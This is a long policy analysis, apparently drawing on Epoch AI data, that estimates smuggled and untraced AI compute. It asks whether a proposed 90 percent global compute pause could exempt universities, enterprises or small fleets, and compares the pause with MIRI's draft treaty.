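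The combined estimate gives more weight to the diversion cases. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two models, which makes the combined range narrower than either model's own. Its lower bound, 290,000, is higher than that of either model. The narrower range would be justified if the models' errors were independent, but both models rely heavily on investigative reporting and on assumptions about how much of the trade reporters see. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider, particularly at the lower end.

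Earlier estimates are broadly similar but provide little independent support. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. For 2024, CNAS estimated 103,000 H100e and Epoch AI estimated 159,000. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate to reach a total of 452,000 through 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's approach for its own model of the dealers.

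Trade records can help check smuggling estimates without relying on dealers or indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $50,000 per Blackwell GPU, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 64,000 GPUs, or 160,000 H100e. The actual number may be lower, because smuggled chips sell at a premium and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips. But this covers only one route, which makes the bottom of Epoch AI's range more plausible.

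### Megaspeed and Supermicro

Two cases, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (about 111,000 H100e), account for nearly 90 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Published reports from late 2026 show no conviction at trial in either case that would establish how much compute reached China.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder, sales manager and contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. The company isn't a defendant. The contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the co-founder pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, while the sales manager remained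 a fugitive.

The guilty plea makes it much more likely that a scheme existed, but doesn't establish the amount. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million of servers reached China, although prosecutors also allege that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the true figure is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The indictment also alleges that the contractor helped show a US official dummy servers in place of real ones that had already left. If so, an inspector's visit is weak evidence unless the inspector can confirm that the machines are genuine.

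The allegation against Megaspeed rests on a gap of 50,000 GPUs between its reported imports and Nvidia's count. Some of those GPUs could have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the month after the department asked for its sales records, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the joint statement that confirmed it in November 2026 announced no charges.

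On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, as Lau and colleagues report. The listing is an administrative measure, not a finding of guilt. In Singapore, police found too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over suspected false declarations about server purchases, though she received a warning. Investigations of the company and six other people continue there, according to NDTV Profit's *'Probe Began In 2024'*. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

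Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission. Whichever account is right, a list of approved or forbidden buyers is of little use unless it includes their subsidiaries.

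### How much mid-tier compute is traced

Mid-tier compute falls into three groups by how much is publicly known about it. It is "named" if the holder is known and has disclosed enough for a reasonable estimate of its chip count. It is "inferred" if the holder is known but the chip count is little more than a guess. The rest is "untraced". Sales totals imply that it exists, but no public record connects it to a particular owner.

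At the end of 2025, the named group held about 1.2 million H100e, mainly at CoreWeave (0.85 million), Tesla (at least 0.12 million) and the large public machines (0.12 million). The figure for public machines leaves out Aurora, whose Intel chips are not in Epoch AI's world total. Nebius and IREN had perhaps 0.1 million between them, judging from Nebius's revenue and IREN's GPU count in the autumn of 2025.

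The inferred group includes Lambda, Crusoe, Nscale and the other GPU clouds that market researchers track, along with smaller research machines. An allowance of 0.4 to 1.1 million H100e seems reasonable for this group. CoreWeave has claimed to be larger than the next 15 combined, and the allowance assumes that these clouds were roughly as small as that uncertain claim suggests.

| Mid-tier compute, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of the mid-tier |
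|---|---|---|
| Named | About 1.2 | 30–45% |
| Inferred | 0.4–1.1 | 10–40% |
| Untraced | 0.3–2.3 | 10–60% |

In the middle of these ranges, about 40 percent of mid-tier compute, or 1.3 million H100e, is untraced. The range is wide mainly because smuggling estimates vary, and a higher estimate leaves fewer untraced chips in the mid-tier.

Counting the smuggled chips with the untraced ones removes this uncertainty. Subtracting the hyperscalers' and xAI's chips and official Chinese purchases from the world total leaves 4.2 million H100e. Subtracting the named and inferred groups as well leaves 1.9 to 2.6 million H100e without a publicly identifiable owner, roughly 10 to 13 percent of the world total. Some of these chips are in China and some are in ordinary companies' server rooms, but the public record doesn't show how many are in each.

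Even this range depends on subtracting the hyperscalers' chips correctly. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction for failing to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had inflated "Other" by around 1 million H100e. That is nearly as much as all the compute in the named group.

The named fleets' share of the compute outside the hyperscalers, xAI and official Chinese purchases probably fell during 2026, from nearly 30 percent to between 15 and 25 percent. Those fleets may have grown to between 2 and 2.5 million H100e by the end of the year, mostly because of CoreWeave, but the total was on course to reach 10 to 14 million.

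A government with access to sellers' records would find invoices for most of the untraced chips. It would still have trouble tracing chips that changed hands or crossed a border after the first recorded sale, and there is no sound estimate of how many did. More than a third of the GPUs that Megaspeed reportedly imported were missing from Nvidia's count. That share is probably far above average, since the size of the gap is one reason the company attracted attention.

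## Whether a 90 percent cut could leave these holders out

A 90 percent cut can leave only a tenth of the world's AI compute running, or about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Exempted chips and chips that the enforcer fails to find both count toward that amount.

### The exemption formula

Let *e* be the exempt share, which includes both the compute that the rules spare and the compute that nobody finds. Let *r* be the fraction of covered compute that keeps running anyway, either with permission or because its owner cheats. The share of the world's compute still running is then:

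*e* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

For a 90 percent cut, this can't be more than 0.10, so:

*r* ≤ (0.10 − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

For example, if *e* is 5 percent, *r* can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 5.3 percent. For a 99 percent cut, the formula uses 0.01 instead of 0.10.

| Exempt share | Covered compute that can keep running, 90% cut | Covered compute that can keep running, 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
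| 0.5% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 2% | 8.2% | Target impossible |
| 5% | 5.3% | Target impossible |
| 10% | 0% | Target impossible |
| More than 10% | Target impossible | Target impossible |

If the exempt share exceeds 10 percent, even switching off every covered chip won't achieve a 90 percent cut. The target becomes easy to miss well before that point. With 9.5 percent exempt, only about one covered chip in 180 can keep running, which leaves almost no margin for emergency services or for owners who cheat.

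The formula describes a single day, but Buterin wants the pause to last one to two years. An exempt owner could spend the pause installing the chips it had in storage and buying more. If an exempt class started with 5 percent of the world's compute and doubled its compute, it would use up the entire 10 percent that the cut leaves. Any exemption would therefore need a limit on new chips.

### Which owners the cut has to cover

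The table adds one group of owners at a time and shows the largest possible cut if every covered chip stops. The middle column treats untraced compute, which no public record connects to an owner, as exempt. The right-hand column shows the cut if governments use sellers' records to find every owner except those with smuggled chips. Cells with three figures give the low, middle and high estimates for the end of 2025.

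| Owners covered | Largest cut, untraced compute exempt | Largest cut, only smuggled chips missed |
|---|---|---|
| The five hyperscalers | 71% | 71% |
| Plus frontier labs (xAI) | 74% | 74% |
| Plus Chinese owners, official purchases | 79% | 79% |
| Plus CoreWeave | 83% | 83% |
| Plus the rest of the ten largest GPU clouds | 85 / 86 / 87% | 85 / 86 / 87% |
| Plus all other GPU clouds | 86 / 87 / 89% | 86 / 90 / 94% |
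| Plus enterprises | 86 / 88 / 89% | 91 / 95 / 97% |
| Plus universities and public laboratories | 87 / 89 / 90.5% | 92 / 97 / 98.5% |

The row for the ten largest clouds is the roughest, because nobody publishes a ranking by chips. The table assumes that the next nine clouds after CoreWeave owned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 million H100e, which is consistent with CoreWeave's claim to be larger than the next 15 combined. In the right-hand column, all the clouds other than CoreWeave own 0.6, 1.4 or 2.2 million, smugglers took 1.6, 0.66 or 0.3 million to China, research institutions own 0.25 million, and enterprises own the rest.

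A cut that covered only the hyperscalers would leave 29 percent of the world's compute running, nearly three times the 10 percent limit. Extending the cut to xAI, China and CoreWeave would still leave 17 percent.

Whether a 90 percent cut is possible after that depends mostly on how many owners governments can find. If untraced compute is exempt, the low and middle estimates never reach 90 percent. The high estimate reaches it only in the last row, where even university clusters have to shut down and covered owners can keep about half a percent of their chips running. If governments can trace owners through sellers' records, the middle and high estimates reach 90 percent once the cut covers all GPU clouds, and the low estimate reaches it once the cut also covers enterprises. The middle estimate barely reaches 90 percent, so a small error in any input could push it to the next row.

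No combination in the table reaches 99 percent. Even the lowest estimate of smuggled chips is 1.5 percent of the world's compute, so reaching 99 percent would require finding some of those chips. The Chinese government could probably find many of them if it took part, which would make the right-hand column somewhat too pessimistic.

### The shift in sales during 2026

Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscalers grew faster in 2026, which makes it harder for a 90 percent cut to leave out the smaller owners. If a cut covers only hyperscalers, frontier labs and official Chinese buyers, and all other owners hold 24 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2026, up from 21 percent, the cut reaches only 76 percent. Adding every GPU cloud would contribute another 9 to 17 points, bringing the total to 85 to 93 percent. The midpoint is 89 percent, so covering the GPU clouds would probably no longer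 be enough without some enterprises too.

Frontier labs will also own a larger share of compute. Epoch AI reports that xAI is aiming for about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2, on top of roughly 300,000 at Colossus 1. Anthropic's own TPUs could add 1.4 million. If both companies finish these projects by the end of 2026, frontier labs will own 5 to 8 percent of a world stock of 40 to 60 million H100e. The hyperscalers' share would then be closer to two-thirds than 71 percent.

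Hyperscalers may, however, hold a larger share of running compute than of chips sold. Tom's Hardware reports that they took about a month to bring Nvidia's newest systems into production, half as long as for the previous generation. If smaller owners take longer, switching off the hyperscalers' chips would remove a slightly larger share of running compute on the first day than their share of chips sold.

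### If China stays out

Official Chinese purchases account for just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, which would fit within the 10 percent limit. But smuggled chips raise China's total to about 6.5 percent on the low estimate, 8 percent on the middle one and 13 percent on the high one. If China didn't take part, the rest of the world could keep 3.7 percent of its compute running in the low case and about 2 percent in the middle case, while in the high case the target would be impossible to meet.

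These figures assume that governments find every other owner and exempt nobody. In the middle case, exempting universities and public laboratories would use up most or all of what is left of the 10 percent that a 90 percent cut allows. If untraced compute were also exempt, the total would be 15 to 18 percent, which would make a 90 percent cut impossible.

Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad doesn't add to the problem, because a cut that covered the cloud would stop it.

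China's share may fall. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no data-center compute revenue from China. If domestic chips, smuggling and a few official imports still doubled China's compute during 2026, from the middle estimate to about 3.3 million H100e, China would hold 5.5 to 8 percent of a world stock that would also have grown. The target could then be met without China, but little other compute could be left out of the cut.

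Smaller countries could use up that room quickly. Sovereign AI projects bought up to 1.5 million H100e in the year to January 2026, or 7.5 percent of the end-2025 stock. Some of those chips may be in countries that would join the pause. But Buterin's wish to avoid coercing small countries is hard to accommodate if they include the Netherlands and Singapore. It probably can't be combined with letting China stay out.

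### Exempting a class of holder

The simplest exemption would cover a whole class of holders, such as universities. The table shows how much room would remain after exempting each class if governments missed no compute except smuggled chips, using the middle estimate of 3.3 percent for those chips.

| Class exempted | Its share of world compute | Exempt share including smuggled chips | Covered compute that can keep running |
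|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and public laboratories | 1–2% | 4–5% | 5–6% |
| CoreWeave alone | About 4% | About 8% | Under 3% |
| Enterprises | 1.5–7.5% | 5–11% | 5.5% at best, otherwise impossible |
| All GPU clouds | 8–15% | 11–18% | Target impossible |

Universities and public laboratories are the only holders that a 90 percent cut could exempt with some margin. Exempting enterprises might work, but nobody could know in advance because the estimate of their compute is so wide. GPU clouds as a class own too much compute to be exempted.

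A covered company could also avoid the cut by selling chips to an exempt affiliate and renting them back. If enterprises were exempt, for example, xAI could move its GPUs to Tesla, which Elon Musk also runs. The boundary around public laboratories is also unclear. If private investors own the center planned at Argonne, an exemption based on location could spare 250,000 H100e of commercial compute there.

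### Exempting small fleets

A size limit would treat a university and a bank alike if they had the same number of chips. But it's hard to know how much compute a given limit would exempt, because the evidence covers large fleets much better than small ones.

The 10 percent limit was 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough to leave out at most 200 fleets of 10,000 H100e, 2,000 fleets of 1,000, or 20,000 fleets of 100. Leaving out fleets of up to 10,000 would be risky, since a few dozen mid-sized GPU clouds and a few hundred companies could use up the whole amount. A cutoff of 100 H100e per fleet looks much safer. If 1,000 universities and 5,000 companies each owned 100 H100e, they would have 600,000, or 3 percent of the world total.

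Any size limit gives owners a reason to split their fleets. A GPU cloud with 50,000 H100e could divide them among 50 companies with 1,000 each and keep all the chips in one building. To prevent this, the rule would have to count chips together if they share an owner, a building or a fast network connection. Applying all three tests would catch most of these arrangements, but also small tenants who rent space in the same building.

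### Exempting users

Another approach would restrict the companies whose AI might be dangerous, whoever owned the chips they used, and exempt everyone else. A rule that stopped only the five largest frontier labs from using compute would cut use by just 38 to 51 percent, which was their share of the compute running at the end of 2025. The companies renting chips to these labs could also rent the freed chips to somebody else.

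A rule based only on who owns the compute has the opposite weakness, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. If the cut spared a GPU cloud, a covered lab could continue its work on compute rented from that cloud.

If CoreWeave were exempt, OpenAI could keep the roughly 500,000 H100e it may have used there at the end of 2025, nearly 30 percent of its compute. If it then outbid the other customers for all 781,000 H100e that CoreWeave had running, it would have about 45 percent as much compute as before. The world total would be the same, since those chips would be running anyway, but a lab that the cut was supposed to stop would have lost only about half its compute.

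Labs can quickly rent compute from new providers, even rivals, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. A frontier lab that had just lost most of its compute would have even more reason to do so.

Exempting only clouds that refuse covered customers would require each cloud to know who ultimately uses its chips, including its customers' customers, such as a lab that rents CoreWeave's chips through Microsoft. A lab could also pay an unknown startup to run its work. The customer-identification rules the United States proposed in 2024 wouldn't be enough, because they applied only to foreign customers.

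Exempting users could help people whom an ownership rule would hurt by accident. For example, a hospital that rents GPUs through Azure would lose them if Microsoft's fleet were shut down. Letting the hospital continue would mean leaving some Microsoft chips on and checking that nobody else used them. Those chips would count toward *r*, so they would have to fit within the same 10 percent.

### Exempting types of hardware

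A rule based on chip type avoids most questions about owners and customers. It could exempt gaming cards and laptops without affecting the formula, because Epoch AI's world total excludes them. But it couldn't exempt only the data-center GPUs in small installations, because a university and Microsoft can buy the same model.

A performance threshold would also change what manufacturers make, as US export rules did when Nvidia designed the H20. Exempting hardware below the threshold would create a similar market for chips just under it, but with buyers worldwide. Limiting the total performance of linked chips would help, but it would turn the hardware rule into another size limit.

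### When the exemption has to be decided

Buterin's proposed signal unlocks either every equipped machine or none, so the three international bodies couldn't exempt universities or hospitals when a pause begins. Any exemption would have to come earlier, when the manufacturer decides whether to build the switch into a chip.

Exempting a university would therefore mean selling it chips without the switch. The manufacturer can't know who will own those chips five years later, and a frontier lab might pay a high price for them second-hand because a pause wouldn't stop them. Wrongly including a buyer would also be permanent, since a hospital that had bought a machine with the switch couldn't get permission to keep it on during a pause.

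In the formula, *e* is the share of compute without the switch, and *r* is the share of equipped compute whose owners have disabled it. Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, republished from his January essay, suggested random checks to verify that the hardware complied. Those checks would keep *r* low but could not reduce *e*.

The chips already in use are the largest exemption. Suppose that a fraction *x* of new compute is sold without the switch and that nobody retires or retrofits old chips. If *G* is the total stock divided by the stock on the day the scheme began, the share without the switch is:

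(1 + *x* × (*G* − 1)) ÷ *G*

This falls to 10 percent when *G* reaches (1 − *x*) ÷ (0.10 − *x*). Epoch AI expected the stock to grow by a factor of two to three in 2026, so the table shows how long *G* would take to reach that value at each rate.

| New compute sold without the switch | Growth needed in the total stock | Time if the stock doubles every year | Time if it triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
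| 0% | 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 2% | 12 times | 3.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 5% | 19 times | 4.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 10% or more | Never enough | – | – |

A small exemption for universities would delay the scheme by only a few months, whereas exempting all GPU clouds could prevent it from ever reaching a 90 percent cut. Retiring old chips would shorten the time needed, but growth might not stay this fast for three or four years.

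Even when a pause achieves a 90 percent cut, all the chips that existed when the scheme began keep running. If the scheme had begun at the end of 2025 with no exemptions, a pause would have amounted to a 90 percent cut once the world had 200 million H100e, with the original 20 million still running. To cut compute to a tenth of its level on the starting day, governments would have to find the existing chips and switch them off or retrofit them.

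Separate signatures for each device would let the three bodies decide on exemptions during the pause, but they would also allow the military exemptions that Buterin wanted to prevent. A scheme that rules those out can't exempt a cancer researcher either.

### The draft agreement from MIRI

A more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), treats small holders very differently. It presents a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, written by members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The draft requires owners to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. It doesn't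 aim for a percentage cut.

Article II sets the threshold at more than 16 H100e of computing capacity, or more memory than 16 H100s have, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work together. The limit is low enough to include many of the smallest holders:

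| Equipment in one place | Covered by the draft? |
|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | No |
| Two servers with eight H100s each | No, because they are exactly at the limit |
| Three servers with eight H100s each | Yes |
| One server with eight Blackwells | Yes |
| Ten H200s | Yes, because they have 1,410 gigabytes of memory |

The draft measures H100e in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Epoch AI uses 8-bit. This makes little difference for most Nvidia chips, but the draft's figure for AMD's MI250X, the chip in the Frontier supercomputer, is about twice Epoch's, so older scientific machines reach the limit with fewer chips.

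The size exemption would cover very little compute. It would take 125,000 owners with 16 H100e each to hold a tenth of the end-2025 stock, and Dell had just over 4,000 AI customers early in 2026. Scher and colleagues chose the 16 H100e threshold partly because few individuals own that many chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Another reason was that a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the draft's limit on training a new model. The same cluster would need only about ten weeks to reach the limit on further training of existing models, which is one-tenth as high. Scher and colleagues add that the cluster threshold might have to be lowered to 8 H100e.

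Covered owners could still keep their chips and run existing AI models on them. They could also train small models freely and medium-sized ones with approval. Article IV allows the coalition's technical body to make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, though the United States or China could veto any exception. Tesla might therefore get permission for large training runs, but its chips would still be under inspection. A university with a cluster of a few hundred H100e would probably have to move it to a monitored data center and use it remotely.

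Scher and colleagues exempt uses rather than owners. This handles rented chips better than exempting GPU clouds would, because the limits on training apply to the work on the chips regardless of who rents them. But it works only if inspectors can tell one kind of work from another. Inspectors would need continuing physical access at first, since Scher and colleagues don't think current chips are secure enough for remote checks. They expect secure mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, and think retrofitting existing chips could then take one to two years if authorities were already tracking those chips.

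The draft's timetable for finding clusters starts with the largest:

| Cluster size | Target for registration |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 H100e | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 H100e | Day 10 |
| More than 100 H100e | Day 100 |
| More than 16 H100e | Year 2 |
| Single chips | Never |

The early targets seem very ambitious. They depend on governments starting to track clusters before the agreement takes effect and on sellers handing over their records. Even then, Scher and colleagues say authorities can't rely on sales records to find domestic clusters of 100 H100e or fewer. They expect authorities to register most chips quickly because most are in large clusters, but they base this on a curve fitted to data on known AI supercomputers. That data could easily miss company server rooms.

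Article V of the treaty gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but the appendix allows up to two years for the smallest. The longer period seems more realistic, but it is as long as Buterin's entire pause. An enforcer who needed a 90 percent cut within weeks would have to treat the smallest clusters as exempt, even if the rules covered them.

Scher and colleagues also argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so success shouldn't be judged by the share of chips under control. Adding new, monitored chips would raise that share without, on their argument, reducing the risk. A 90 percent cut would have left 2 million H100e running at the end of 2025. A year later, with 40 to 60 million in the world, the same cut would leave 4 to 6 million.

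## What exempted compute could do

A 90 percent cut could have left at most 2 million H100e running at the end of 2025, more than the 1.74 million available to OpenAI. If one developer got all of it, the cut might hardly slow frontier development. But if it were split among 20,000 owners who had 100 H100e each and worked separately, none could come close to the frontier. The effect of an exemption therefore depends on both the spared compute's share of the world total and how much of it can be used on one model.

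### What a fleet can train in 90 days

Developers measure training compute in arithmetic operations:

operations = H100e × operations per second × utilization × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Utilization is the fraction of that peak that goes into useful training work, assumed here to be 40 percent. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so for 100,000 H100e:

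100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 million = about 3 × 10²⁶ operations

According to published estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The largest estimate published by September 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. The last three columns show how long each fleet would need to perform as many operations.

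| Fleet | Operations in 90 days | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months | 19 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 3 × 10²⁵ | 12 days | 2 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 day | 6 days | 5 months |

Buterin's pause would last one to two years, so a 90-day estimate understates what an exempt owner could do. In two years, 1,000 H100e could exceed GPT-4's training compute, and 10,000 could reach half of Grok 4's. The supercomputer El Capitan could match Grok 4's training compute in about 11 months if its laboratory used it for nothing else.

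Newer estimates are scarce because Epoch AI has little data on how closed frontier models released after early 2025 were trained. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. A fleet of 100,000 H100e would need four years for a run that size, but CoreWeave's whole fleet could complete it in about three months.

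These times cover only the final training run. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, as Epoch AI points out, so a developer starting from scratch would need much more compute. A developer with a tested training recipe would need less, and a frontier lab that moved to exempt chips would already have one.

### Running existing models

Exempt owners could also run existing models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's capabilities index. An exempt university could therefore keep using models nearly as capable as the best that existed when the pause began.

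Even a small fleet could run many copies of an AI model. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token it produces, which takes about 74 billion operations. If 1,000 H100e ran at 10 percent of their peak, they would produce about 1.4 million tokens per second, enough for about 27,000 copies writing 50 tokens per second each. The 10 percent is a guess, and a larger model would allow fewer copies. Thousands of copies could write software or help with AI research, so small exempt fleets could contribute to AI progress without a large training run.

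### Displaced customers

Exempt compute would matter more than its share of total compute suggests if frontier labs could rent it. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $2 an hour for an H100, 100,000 H100e would cost about $430 million for 90 days. At ten times that price, they would cost $4.3 billion, less than a tenth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A paused lab would lose revenue as well as its chips, but it might still outbid almost every university or hospital. Medical researchers could then be unable to afford chips that were exempted to protect their work.

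Older chips exempted because they seemed obsolete would still find customers. Gulf News (2026) reports that CoreWeave's rental prices for Ampere and Hopper chips, the two generations before Blackwell, rose 30 to 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026 from the quarter before. Chief executive Michael Intrator said that CoreWeave could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was holding some back.

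Rents would probably rise in a pause, but there is no good basis for estimating by how much. The prices above rose while the world's supply of compute was growing quickly, whereas a pause would cut that supply by nine-tenths and might bankrupt some customers.

### Training across separate sites

In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step, so they need very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so the links between sites can be much slower.

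The largest companies already train models across multiple sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in several data centers. The training runs below are more relevant to smaller owners because they used slower connections.

| Run | Model size | Sites | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion parameters | Up to 14, with 112 H100s in total | Computing 82% of the time |
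| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion parameters | Up to 20 at once, with at least eight B200s each | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion parameters | Four regions of the United States | More than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |

Covenant-72B is the most striking case because anyone with suitable hardware could join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed changes to the model over ordinary internet links. An automated check chose which contributions to use. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part overall. The model did about as well on standard tests as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text.

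The 94.5 percent figure accounts only for time lost to communication, so it isn't comparable to the 40 percent utilization assumed above. A participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in each 20-minute round. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that took 5.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. Eight B200s count as 20 H100e, so their utilization was about 20 percent, half the assumed rate. The whole run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fortieth of GPT-4's total and a thousandth of Grok 4's.

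At that efficiency, about 640 such servers could match GPT-4's total training compute in 90 days. The real number would be higher because models learn less from each operation as more sites take part. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase had that effect, the run would need about 3,000 servers, or 60,000 H100e. Nobody has tried training across nearly that many sites, so this estimate is rough. Each server would still have only 20 H100e, so a rule that exempted fleets of up to 100 H100e would exempt them all.

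A few medium-sized data centers could probably cooperate more easily than thousands of small ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which many data centers already have. In separate tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models.

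The system can also combine different generations of chip. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) mixed two types of Google TPU whose speeds differed by 18 percent, then added further delays. The resulting model did about as well as one trained with every site waiting for the slowest. They also simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. Their method kept 88 percent of computing time useful, compared with 58 percent for the best conventional method. Their real experiments used only thousands of chips, and the largest model they compared directly with conventional training had 9 billion parameters.

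Epoch AI doesn't expect training over the internet to catch up with the frontier this decade. The compute used in the largest internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but at the end of 2025 these runs still used about a thousand times less compute than the largest frontier models. If a pause stopped growth at the frontier, internet training growing 20-fold a year would close a thousandfold gap in about 2.3 years, slightly longer than Buterin's pause. Closing the gap would also require far more chips than these projects have ever assembled, and the exempt owners might not want to contribute theirs.

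### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* every year, software progress makes up for a tenfold cut after this many years:

ln 10 ÷ ln *g*

Estimates of *g* differ so much that the answer ranges from less than a year to more than five.

| Source | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time to make up for a tenfold cut |
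|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | Less than 1.5 times | More than 5 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 2.5 years (range 1.1 to 5.5) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months |

These sources measure different things. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the most weight to the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls after other models have reached it. It forecasts a 20-fold reduction over the next year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could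 change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Small owners may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. An earlier estimate held that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used experiments and a literature review, and could explain less than a hundredfold gain for small training runs. Most of the gains it could explain at larger scales came from two changes that help more as runs grow: the transformer, a new type of neural network, and a better balance between model size and training data. If later advances follow the same pattern, a university with 1,000 H100e will gain much less from them than a frontier lab would.

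But small developers can also train on the outputs of better models, which is often called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this could reduce the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Distillation would help exempt owners approach the frontier as it stood when the pause began, but not move past it.

A cut would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test them. The times in the table are therefore probably too short. At the central estimate of 2.5-fold improvement a year, a tenfold cut would still have much of its effect after one year and some of it after two. At rates near the top of the range, software improvements could fully offset the cut before the pause ended.

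The AI systems that exempt owners keep running could also accelerate AI research. Tadepalli models AI systems doing this research with a fixed amount of compute, and their progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this figure isn't a probability, and the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. In the model, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly software improves, not on how much compute there is, so a 90 percent cut in compute would delay the acceleration without preventing it.

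### The case for exemptions

Much of the world's AI compute does work that has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced labs use less than half of it, and lists biology, robotics and recommendation systems among the other uses. A uniform cut meant to slow a few companies would therefore also stop a lot of science. MIRI's draft treaty partly addresses this by allowing exceptions for medical technology.

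Leaving out small owners would also make enforcement easier. Large computing centers are an attractive target for regulators because they are "easily detectable and concentrated in the hands of a few entities", according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Epoch AI similarly argues that as long as only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models, "governments can relatively easily regulate them". These points explain why an enforcer might start with the largest sites and perhaps cover only those, though neither source argues for an exemption.

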